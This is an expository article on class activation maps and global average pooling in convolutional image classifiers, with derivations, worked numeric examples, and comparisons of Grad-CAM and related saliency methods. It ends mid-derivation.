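# Class activation mapping and global average pooling: locating the evidence a convolutional network uses

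## Convolutional networks and global average pooling

Class activation mapping produces a heatmap, the class activation map (CAM), whose bright areas mark the parts of an image that raised a neural network's score for a class, such as "dog" or "bedroom". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The technique is used with convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). It applies most directly to networks that end in global average pooling (GAP), a step that replaces each of the last grids of activations with its average. Researchers first used GAP to make classifiers smaller and less prone to overfitting, and only later noticed that it could help locate the evidence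 for a class.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. In an example from Li and colleagues, the image measures 32 by 32 pixels and a filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours, which makes 75 weights. The layer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number under it, and adds up the products and a constant (the bias). Then it slides the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions in each direction, so it produces a 28 by 28 grid, called a feature map or channel. Six filters produce six feature maps. The network then applies an activation function to each sum, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and turns negative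 ones into zero.

The filter applies the same weights at every position, so its feature map records where in the image one pattern occurs. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack of maps, so ten filters of 5 by 5 by 6 turn the six maps into ten maps of 24 by 24. First-layer filters tend to pick up edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the maps by keeping the largest or average value in each small block. In their survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2015) trace this design to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 and to the digit-reading networks that Yann LeCun's group trained from 1990.

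The region of the image that can influence one cell of a feature map is that cell's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a plain chain of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ that move $s_l$ cells at a time (the stride):

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

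Two layers of 5-wide filters with stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 pixels wide. Adding a 2-wide pooling layer with stride 2 between them widens it to 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 = 14 pixels, because each step above the pooling layer covers two pixels below it. Deep networks have much wider receptive fields, such as 212 pixels for VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, and 483 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. These networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, so a cell in ResNet-50's last map can depend on any pixel in the image. This makes a heatmap harder to interpret, because it assigns each cell to one place. But pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more paths to the cell, and so more weight, than pixels at its edge.

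At the end, the network has to convert its last feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For class $c$ with score $S_c$,

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

so scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Scores of 105, 103 and 101 give exactly the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences.

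### Why fully connected layers obscure location

LeNet, AlexNet and VGG, the best-known classifiers up to 2014, all use fully connected layers to turn feature maps into class scores. The network flattens the last feature maps into one list, and each output of the next layer has its own weight for every entry. VGG-16's convolutional part ends with 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells, which flatten into 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs.

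Fully connected layers do not take into account which cells were neighbours. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of shuffling the pixels of every training image by the same fixed rule and retraining a fully connected network. The network reaches the same accuracy, although a person would see only static in the shuffled images.

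If a network had only one fully connected layer, each class score would be a sum of 25,088 products, and adding up the 512 products that belong to one cell would give that cell's share. Stacking fully connected layers with ReLU between them prevents this. For example, if a hidden unit receives 2 from a cell on the dog's head and 2 from a cell on its tail, with a bias of −3, its output is 1. Removing either cell lowers the sum to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Each cell therefore seems to account for the whole output of 1, and the two shares add up to 2. VGG-16 has 8,192 such hidden units in two successive layers, so there is no unique way to divide the class score among the 49 positions. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) called fully connected layers a black box between the convolutions and the class labels, and proposed doing without them in *Network In Network*.

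### Network in Network

Lin and colleagues changed the standard design in two ways. First, they replaced each linear filter with a small multilayer network that slides over the image in the same way. In practice, this is an ordinary convolution followed by convolutions of width 1, which mix the channels at each position separately. Second, they had the last of these layers produce one feature map per class. The network averages each map over all its positions and sends the averages straight to softmax, so the average of the "cat" map is the score for "cat".

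"Network in Network" gives three reasons for global average pooling. The pooling layer has no parameters, so it cannot overfit, meaning fit accidents of the training images that do not recur in new ones. Training raises the average of the "cat" map when the image shows a cat, so each value in the map can be read as the network's confidence in "cat" at that position. The average also doesn't depend on where in the map the values are, so the score should tolerate shifts of the object.

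When the layers below have strides, however, the result is exactly the same only for shifts by a multiple of the product of all the strides, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* explains. For VGG-16 that product is 32 pixels. Padding also disturbs the result near the borders, because a 3 by 3 filter covers a pixel in only six positions at an edge and four at a corner, instead of nine.

For a VGG-like output of 7 by 7 by 512 and 1,000 classes, a linear layer on the flattened output needs about 25.1 million weights, while a linear layer after GAP needs 512,000. The linear layer is still needed after GAP because the number of maps doesn't have to equal the number of classes. Most later networks use this arrangement of GAP followed by one linear layer, which is called a "GAP network" below.

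| Final part of the network | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16's three fully connected layers | 123,633,664 | 9,192 | 123,642,856 |
| One fully connected layer | 25,088,000 | 1,000 | 25,089,000 |
| GAP, then one linear layer | 512,000 | 1,000 | 513,000 |

A single fully connected layer needs 49 weights for each pair of channel and class, one per position in the 7 by 7 map, while the GAP network needs only one. Most of VGG's weights are in its first fully connected matrix, which is 25,088 by 4,096. Dive into Deep Learning's *Network in Network (NiN)* gives the size of the same matrix in the smaller VGG-11 as almost 400 MB, at a time when a phone had 512 MB of memory in total.

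Lin and colleagues tested GAP's regularising effect (its protection against overfitting) on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 held out for testing. They changed only the end of the network. A fully connected layer gave a test error of 11.59%. Adding dropout, which sets half of that layer's inputs to zero at random during training, lowered the error to 10.88%. Using GAP instead of the fully connected layer gave 10.41%.

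The order matches their prediction, but the last step is a difference of only 47 test images, and they report a single error rate for each design, with no spread over repeated trainings. All three networks also used dropout between the earlier layers, which had a much larger effect. Without it, the GAP version's error was 14.51%. The order did not hold in their second experiment, on a conventional convolutional network with linear filters. There GAP's error was 16.46%, lower than the 17.56% of a fully connected layer but slightly higher than the 15.99% of the same layer with dropout. Lin and colleagues suggested that GAP is too demanding for linear filters, which have to produce a usable confidence map for each class without help from later layers.

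Results on larger networks fit that explanation. In the class activation mapping paper, Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from three well-known ImageNet classifiers and added a convolutional layer, GAP and one linear layer. (ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually benchmarked on 1,000 categories.) VGG's top-guess error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, and its error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, then fell to 44.9% when they added two more. So the textbook claim that averaging did not harm accuracy is about right for networks with enough convolutional layers before the average, but wrong for shallow ones.

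Lin and colleagues also plotted the strongest 10% of activations in the maps for some CIFAR-10 test images. In the correct class's map, these activations fell roughly where the object was, most clearly for objects with a firm shape such as cars, even though the network had been trained only on class names and not on positions. They showed only a handful of chosen images, did not measure the effect, and left object detection as a possible next step.

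### Two findings about location

Around the same time, two other groups found that networks trained without any positions contain a good deal of information about position.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two networks with AlexNet's layout. One had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs, without object labels, into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. The other had learned ImageNet's object categories. To find out what the scene network relied on, they took pictures it classified correctly and repeatedly deleted the object whose loss lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. At the end, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the bookcase in 96% of bookstores, and the paintings in 81% of art galleries.

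They then measured the receptive fields of single channels, which they called units. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it most, covered an 11 by 11 pixel patch of each image at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical width was 195 pixels, but the measured width averaged 72 in the scene network and 70 in the ImageNet network. A cell in that layer therefore reflects a much smaller part of the image than the theoretical width suggests, which helps when drawing a heatmap from such cells. These figures come from one shallow design, though, and do not carry over to ResNet-50, which has a theoretical width of 483 pixels.

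To find out what each channel responded to, Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly. The workers named the common theme and marked the regions that did not fit it. Zhou and colleagues defined precision as the share of regions that fitted, and accepted only labels with a precision above 75%. Of the 256 channels in the scene network's last pooling layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. The detectors had mostly appeared for objects that helped the network classify scenes. The number of channels for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, and at only 0.54 with how common it was in the images.

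The term "detector" is open to dispute. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, pointed out that precision over the top 60 images is a lenient test. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per category, so a channel could give its 60 strongest responses to lamps while missing most other lamps. They recorded the responses of AlexNet's channels and hidden units to 721,536 correctly classified images, and found that even the most selective ones missed many members of their category, responded to many non-members, or both. Channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had labelled as detectors did no better. This standard is strict because it scores each unit against whole image categories, so a channel for dogs' heads would fail as a detector of any one breed. The dispute matters less for class activation mapping, because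 the map adds up hundreds of channels, and a channel that misses half the lamps can still activate in the right place when it does respond.

*Is object localization for free?* (Oquab, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) takes a network that classifies a 224 by 224 window and converts its fully connected layers to convolutions, which gives the same result as sliding the whole network over a larger picture in steps of 32 pixels. A picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels then yields a 58 by 26 grid of scores for every class. Global max pooling takes the highest value in each grid as the class score, so during training the gradient for each class passes only through the best-scoring window. Training raises the score of the best "aeroplane" window, and of others like it, when the picture is labelled "aeroplane", and lowers the score of the best "car" window when the picture has no car in it.

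Oquab and colleagues trained on image labels alone, then checked whether the peak of each grid fell within a hand-drawn box around an object of that class, with 18 pixels of tolerance. On Pascal VOC 2012, a benchmark of cluttered photographs with 20 classes, their method reached an average precision of 74.5%, while always guessing the centre of the picture scored 50.9%. R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes, scored 74.8% after they reduced its output to one box centre per class for the comparison. On Microsoft COCO, which has 80 classes and many small objects, their method scored 41.2% and the centre guess scored 19.1%.

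The peak shows where an object is but very little about how far it extends. When predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least half (an intersection over union of 0.5), the score on Pascal VOC dropped to 11.74%. The researchers attributed this partly to the network's tendency to respond to distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller. Some COCO classes had high classification scores but poor location scores. Baseball bats were one example, because a baseball field is enough evidence that a bat is somewhere in the picture.

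In the class activation mapping paper, Zhou and colleagues connected these results to GAP. Convolutional channels carry information about location, which fully connected layers lose. A GAP network has no fully connected layer except the final linear one, so applying that layer's weights to the maps before averaging shows where the score came from. They preferred the average to Oquab's maximum because a maximum depends on one cell, whereas every cell of an object that responds raises the average. Averaging should therefore encourage the network to cover the object's full extent. Their comparison favoured averaging by a small margin.

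By then GAP was already spreading because of its other advantages. ResNet and DenseNet both end in global average pooling followed by one linear classifier, as do the ResNeXt and RegNet families, which Dive into Deep Learning also covers in *Modern Convolutional Neural Networks*. Class activation maps can be computed for these networks without redesigning or retraining them.

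## The formula for a class activation map, and what it proves

The averaging step in a GAP network and the layer after it are both linear, so swapping their order gives the same class score. Weighting and adding the maps before averaging produces a grid with one number per position, called the class activation map. The algebra is exact, but it covers only the last feature grid, and producing a finished heatmap takes several more steps.

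### Deriving the map

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$ in the final linear layer. Zhou and colleagues write the pooled value of a channel as $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$ and the class score as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Putting the first expression into the second gives a double sum. Each weight is the same at every position, so it can move inside the sum over positions, and the two sums can then change places:

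$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} w_k^c f_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \Bigl[ \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \Bigr]$$

The inner sum on the right is one number per position, and the grid of these numbers is the map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

Zhou and colleagues' modified VGG network, for example, ends in 1,024 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The "dog" value of a cell is the sum of its 1,024 activations, each multiplied by the "dog" weight for its feature map. The 196 cell values add up to the "dog" score.

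Most networks in use differ from this version in two details. Zhou and colleagues describe $F_k$ in words as an average but write it as a sum. With a true average over $Z$ cells, the score is the mean of the map and not its total. The pattern in the map stays the same, but the probabilities do not, because a sum makes every score $Z$ times larger for the same weights. Zhou and colleagues also set the bias $b_c$ of each class score to zero, because it had little or no effect on accuracy. Most networks keep it, which gives

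$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) + b_c$$

The bias is the same for every image, so it has no location. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds it to every cell, which makes the mean of the map equal to the score again. This also moves the map's zero point, which separates cells that count for the class from cells that count against it.

The derivation doesn't use softmax, so it also applies to networks that predict a quantity, and to any new linear classifier that takes the averages as input. Zhou and colleagues drew maps for datasets the network wasn't trained on by fitting a linear support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) to the GAP outputs and using its weights in place of the original ones.

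All classes share the same feature maps and differ only in their weights. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that the linear layer gives the same scores if it runs before the pooling as a convolution of width 1, so a network can produce every class's map in a single pass.

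### An example with two classes

Take a network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

$$f_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The average of each is 1. Class A has weights 1 and −0.5, and class B has weights 0.5 and 1, with no biases. The class activation maps are

$$M_A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

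The maps for A and B have means of 0.5 and 1.5, which are the class scores. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.269 for A and 0.731 for B, so the network predicts B. The map for A shows strong evidence in the top left corner and some evidence against A in the bottom row.

### From the grid to the heatmap

Zhou and colleagues only enlarged the map to the size of the image. The procedure that Chowdhury and colleagues describe has since become common. It sets negative values to zero, enlarges the map, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Software then colours the result and lays it over the picture, and each step in this procedure discards some information.

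Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class. The map for A becomes 4 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. Its mean rises from 0.5 to 1, so it no longer accounts for the score. A viewer also cannot tell the top right cell, which had no effect, from the bottom cells, which lowered the score.

Enlarging a class activation map to the size of the image adds no information. A 7 by 7 map has 49 values and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each value corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which changes the values evenly between neighbouring cell centres. The smooth outlines of a typical heatmap come from this interpolation, not from the network.

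Rescaling removes the absolute size of the evidence. One version divides every value by the largest. Another, min-max normalisation, subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the range. With either one, dividing every value in a map by a hundred leaves the heatmap unchanged. In the example, the top left cell contributes 4 to class A's map and 2 to class B's, but it has the value 1 in both heatmaps. This is why Chowdhury and colleagues warn against comparing heatmap values between classes. Subtracting B's heatmap from A's gives 0 in that cell, so the difference no longer shows the only cell that favours A over B.

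The choice of version matters when the map has unclipped negative values. Min-max normalisation turns A's map into 1 and 0.2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so the cell with no effect looks like weak evidence for A. A single very low cell raises the others in the same way. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found such low points in the maps of many test images. The low points brightened the background, so a cut-off between object and background that suited the whole dataset was too low for these images. Dividing by the maximum avoids this because negative values don't affect the scaling.

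### Different maps for the same predictions

The derivation explains a class score, but the network outputs probabilities, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The map can therefore change while the predictions stay the same.

If both classes' weights on $f_2$ go up by 3, the scores become 3.5 and 4.5. They still differ by 1, so the probabilities do not change, but the largest values in A's map move from the top left corner to the bottom row. Subtracting 2 from all four weights also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but then every value in both maps is zero or negative, so clipping produces a blank heatmap.

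| Weights on $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Map for A (top row; bottom row) | Map for B | Scores of A and B | Probability of A | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, −0.5; B: 0.5, 1 | 4, 0; −1, −1 | 2, 0; 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.269 | 2, 0; −3, −3 |
| 3 added to both weights on $f_2$ | 4, 0; 5, 5 | 2, 0; 8, 8 | 3.5, 4.5 | 0.269 | 2, 0; −3, −3 |
| 2 subtracted from every weight | −4, 0; −5, −5 | −6, 0; −2, −2 | −3.5, −2.5 | 0.269 | 2, 0; −3, −3 |

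Adding a number $\delta$ to every class's weight on channel $k$ raises every class score by $\delta F_k$. This amount depends on the image but is the same for every class, so the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every input. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes both effects in the table and calls them additive logit shift and sign collapse.

Setpal and Liu (2026) state the most general form of the ambiguity in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. Adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever the numbers are. Changing the final weights can only add combinations of the existing feature maps, but for a single image, a network with 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid usually has enough different maps to build almost any pattern.

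Kim and colleagues had earlier pointed out a simpler case, adding the same constant to the whole map. Min-max normalisation undoes that change, but not the one in the table, because the values added there follow the pattern of $f_2$. Methods that explain a score through its gradient have the same problem. According to *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), adding the same function of the image to every score can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss.

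Ordinary training narrows the choice. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for one channel's weights add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of those weights. Weight decay, a penalty in most training recipes that pulls weights towards zero, gradually shrinks this average to almost nothing. The maps of all the classes then add up to about zero in every cell, and each map measures support relative to the average class. In the example, the weights of A become 0.25 and −0.75, and its map has 1 and 0 in the top row and −1.5 twice in the bottom row. The heatmap of such a network is therefore not arbitrary, but a value of zero means that the class gets as much support as the average class, not that there is no evidence for it.

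### The contrast map

Subtracting the map of one class from that of another removes everything the two have in common, including any shared shift. The last column of the table shows the result, which is the same for all three sets of weights. This contrast map also has a direct link to the probabilities, because the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

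$$\log\frac{P_A}{P_B} = S_A - S_B = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\bigl(M_A(x,y) - M_B(x,y)\bigr) + b_A - b_B$$

In the example, the top left cell contributes 0.5 to this logarithm, the top right cell contributes 0, and each bottom cell contributes −0.75, for a total of −1. The top left cell looked like strong evidence for A, but it is weaker in the contrast map because half of its value also supports B.

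Setpal and Liu proved that contrast maps do not change when the same grid is added to every class's map, and that the full set of contrasts between one class and all the others determines that class's probability. Their proof uses a gradient-based variant of the class activation map, which in a GAP network equals the original map divided by the number of cells. With 1,000 classes, each class has 999 contrasts, so a user has to choose one rival class or summarise the contrasts. Setpal and Liu summarise them by subtracting the average map of all classes from the class's own map.

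They needed this because they wanted to use the map in training. The ambiguity would let a network avoid a penalty on its ordinary map by shifting all the maps together, without changing any prediction. Their loss instead uses a mask of the object in each training image to penalise any nonzero values of the contrast map outside the object.

On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained in this way reached 75.75% accuracy, against 74.83% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 82.92% to 81.85%, so the gain was about as large as the loss. Two older methods, which penalise ordinary maps, did not beat ordinary training in this comparison, and Setpal and Liu suspect that the ambiguity is the reason. But both beat it with a finer map of 14 by 14 cells, so the ambiguity can be only part of the explanation.

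### Four responses to the ambiguity

The contrast map leaves the network unchanged but shows the evidence for one class over another. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for classes that look alike. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, for example, are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the ordinary maps for the two species were almost identical, because the blue body raises both scores.

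Finer-CAM explains the difference $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. In a GAP network, this amounts to using the weights $w_k^c - \gamma w_k^d$. The method averages the results for three similar classes and only then sets negative values to zero, because subtracting maps with the negative values already removed gave noisy results. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods. Most of the methods differ in how they weight the feature maps or which layer they use, while Finer-CAM changes the score that the map explains.

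The default strength is 0.6, but the shared shift cancels completely only at a strength of 1. For the table's first row, Finer-CAM with B as the only rival gives a map for A with 2.8 and 0 in the top row and −2.2 in both bottom cells. For the table's second row, the bottom values become 0.2. The peak stays in the right place this time, but the bottom values change sign, so the default strength reduces the ambiguity without removing it.

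Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five collections of similar-looking classes, including birds, cars and aircraft, mostly with a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image-text model. They hid the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the map and measured how much more the correct class's probability fell than that of its closest rival. On a set of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that gives the same map as class activation mapping in a GAP network, and 0.192 for Finer-CAM.

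The measure favours a method that compares the same two classes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. When they used only the second-ranked class as the rival, the relative drop rose to 0.198, but with only the fourth-ranked class it was 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. A standard deletion score, which tracks only the correct class as pixels disappear, hardly changed (0.079 and 0.076, where lower is better). On the CUB-200 bird photographs, the share of the map's value inside the box around the bird rose from 58.2% to 62.9%. Finer-CAM therefore seems to find details that separate two classes, but there is little sign that it is better in general at finding the evidence for a class.

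Kim and colleagues instead changed the network so that its map would consist of probabilities. An ordinary map cannot consist of probabilities, because the probability of a class does not split into a share for each cell. In the example, applying softmax in each cell separately gives class A probabilities of 0.881, 0.5, 0.047 and 0.047. These average 0.369, but the network's output for class A is 0.269.

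Their method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), treats the position of the decisive cue as a hidden variable. One branch of the network estimates the probability that the cue lies in each cell, and these probabilities add up to 1. Another branch estimates the class probabilities in each cell, assuming the cue is there. The map is the product of the two. If the first branch gives a cell a probability of 0.8 and the second gives class A a probability of 0.9 in that cell, the cell's value for A is 0.72. The sum of a class's values over all the cells is exactly the probability that the network outputs for that class. Adding the same number to every class score in a cell has no effect, because the softmax in that cell cancels it.

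The training labels contain only the class, so the network has to learn the position of the cue. At each step, the better of the two training methods estimates how likely each cell was to hold the cue, given the correct class. It then trains each cell towards that class in proportion to its estimate. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation.

Kim and colleagues took 191 pairs of species from CUB-200 that differ in one to three body parts, such as the head and wings. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked whether the largest differences fell on those parts. Average precision was 34.3% for CALM and 29.6% for class activation maps. CALM reached only 27.3% with the simpler training method, which directly maximises the probability of the correct class. The comparison may be unfair to class activation maps, because Kim and colleagues define them as rescaled to run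 from 0 to 1. As the example showed, subtracting rescaled maps can erase the evidence that separates two classes. Subtracting the raw maps would have been a fairer comparison.

With the better training method, CALM also lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 70.4%, although it raised accuracy on CUB-200 from 70.6% to 71.8%. Its map of a single species covers too little of the bird to locate it well. On CUB-200, these maps had a localisation score of 52.5%, against 61.1% for class activation maps. Adding up the maps of all 200 species raised CALM's score to 65.4%.

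Oh and Noh propose a smaller change. They keep the original classifier and train a second output layer beside it, which answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Raising all the scores together would raise all of this layer's probabilities, so the shared shift is no longer arbitrary. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of correctly placed boxes, given the right class, rose from 60.8% to 62.7% for class activation maps but fell from 55.3% to 53.6% for Grad-CAM. The drawback is that the heatmap explains the new layer, while the prediction still comes from the old one.

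*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) removes the final weights. It assigns each class a fixed group of channels, about six per class in its 100-class network. The class score is the average of that group over all its channels and positions, so the average of the group's feature maps is the class activation map. No final weights remain for a shared shift to alter. The network divides each score by the sum of all the scores instead of using softmax, so adding the same amount to every score would change the output. Only multiplying every score by the same factor would leave the output unchanged, and that does not affect the pattern in the map.

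They mainly wanted to make the channels readable at every depth, so they also changed the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Each layer can now change its input only a little. The tenth layer, for example, keeps nine tenths of its input and adds a new term of at most one tenth. A channel's feature map therefore changes gradually until it reaches its final form.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network reached 81.78% accuracy. The same network with an ordinary linear output layer reached 77.50%, so the fixed groups did not reduce accuracy there. A ResNet-18 reached 77.74% with the same basic training and 83.44% with a standard training recipe. The design has not been tried on the full 1,000 classes, where six channels per class would require 6,000 channels.

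These maps cannot show evidence against a class, because the activations are all zero or positive. A trash can next to a shipping crate lowers the probability of "crate" only by raising the score of another class. Farvardin and Chapman call this a limitation and suggest using the evidence for other classes as evidence against the chosen one, which would amount to a contrast map.

### Where the proof stops

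The derivation proves that the values in the last grid add up to the score. This is a fact about arithmetic, so it also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Contrast maps and the redesigned networks remove the ambiguity between classes, but they start from the same grid and have the same limit.

Enlarging the map puts each cell's value on the part of the picture with the same relative position. The algebra doesn't justify this step, because averaging ignores position. Mirroring all the feature maps from left to right just before the pooling layer would leave every score unchanged, and the cell values would still add up correctly, but the heatmap would highlight the wrong side of the picture. A convolutional layer can also shift positions by a smaller amount. A 3 by 3 filter with a weight of 1 at the middle of its left edge and zeros elsewhere moves the whole feature map one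 cell to the right, which is 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image with a 7 by 7 grid.

Zhou and colleagues wrote that the map shows the importance of the *activation* at each grid position, and that they *expect* each channel to respond to some pattern within its receptive field. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field of a cell covers the whole image, so even if that expectation holds, the pattern may not be in the pixels beneath the cell.

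Setpal and Liu prove that cells where all the contrast maps are zero contribute nothing to the final sum. This doesn't support their conclusion that the corresponding region of the image contributes nothing. The pixels in that region also feed neighbouring cells, so changing those pixels can still change the prediction.

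## Grad-CAM and the other saliency methods that followed

A class activation map requires a GAP network. VGG is not a GAP network, and an image captioning system produces words instead of class scores. Later methods replace the final layer's weights with quantities that can be computed for any network, such as gradients or the effect of masking. On a GAP network, several of these methods reproduce the class activation map. On other networks, they can highlight different parts of the same image, even in an example small enough to check by hand.

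### Maps over pixels and maps over features

Saliency methods differ in where they compute the map (at the pixels or at a late layer) and in how they measure importance (with weights, gradients or masking).

The simplest pixel-level method, input gradients, computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass (the calculation that also supplies gradients during training) gives all these derivatives. The resulting map is detailed but noisy. In deep networks the gradient changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, and Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare the result to white noise.

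A gradient also measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) starts from the linear model, where people multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what the feature added. In a deep network the gradient corresponds to the coefficient, so the natural equivalent is gradient times input. But gradients can miss a feature that mattered. If a unit's output rises with its input up to 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though the output would have been 0 without the input.

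Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pixel maps by changing how gradients pass back through a ReLU. Normally a gradient passes wherever the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients, which leaves crisp outlines of the objects. But in *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that its maps for the two classes were nearly identical on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. A likely reason, which Draelos and Carin cite, is that the altered rule partly reconstructs the input image.

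Occlusion uses masking instead of gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time, like the test that Zhou and colleagues ran on single channels, but records how far the class score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. The maps depend on the class and show a measured change in the network's output. The method is slow because every position of the patch needs its own forward pass. Moving the patch one pixel at a time over a 224-pixel image takes about 50,000 passes.

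Class activation maps avoid the noise and the heavy computation by working on the last feature maps, but their grid is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM, because it combines the most abstract features with some remaining information about position.

### Gradients in place of weights

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, needs the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in the last feature maps:

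$$g_k^c(x,y) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

It averages this gradient over the $Z$ positions of each channel to get one weight per channel. Then it adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} g_k^c(x,y), \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Bigr)$$

The user runs the image through the network once, picks a class, and runs the backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer. Software then enlarges the map as before. Grad-CAM leaves the network's design and weights unchanged, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that Zhou and colleagues saw when they rebuilt VGG with GAP.

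Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to captions and to systems that answer questions about pictures. One such system answered "Tennis ball" to the question "What is the person hitting?", and they concluded from the heatmap that the system had guessed from the context without using the ball. The heatmap makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because several non-linear layers lie between the feature maps and the answer.

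The Grad-CAM paper also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In a picture of a striped cat, for example, the coarse Grad-CAM map selects the cat and the guided backpropagation map adds its stripes. However, the fine details come from guided backpropagation, which gives almost the same picture for every class.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they left it out, their error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But they drew each box around cells above 15% of the map's maximum, which already excludes negative cells. The ReLU therefore probably helped by keeping very low values from distorting the map when it was rescaled or enlarged.

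### Why Grad-CAM equals class activation mapping on a GAP network

In a GAP network, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

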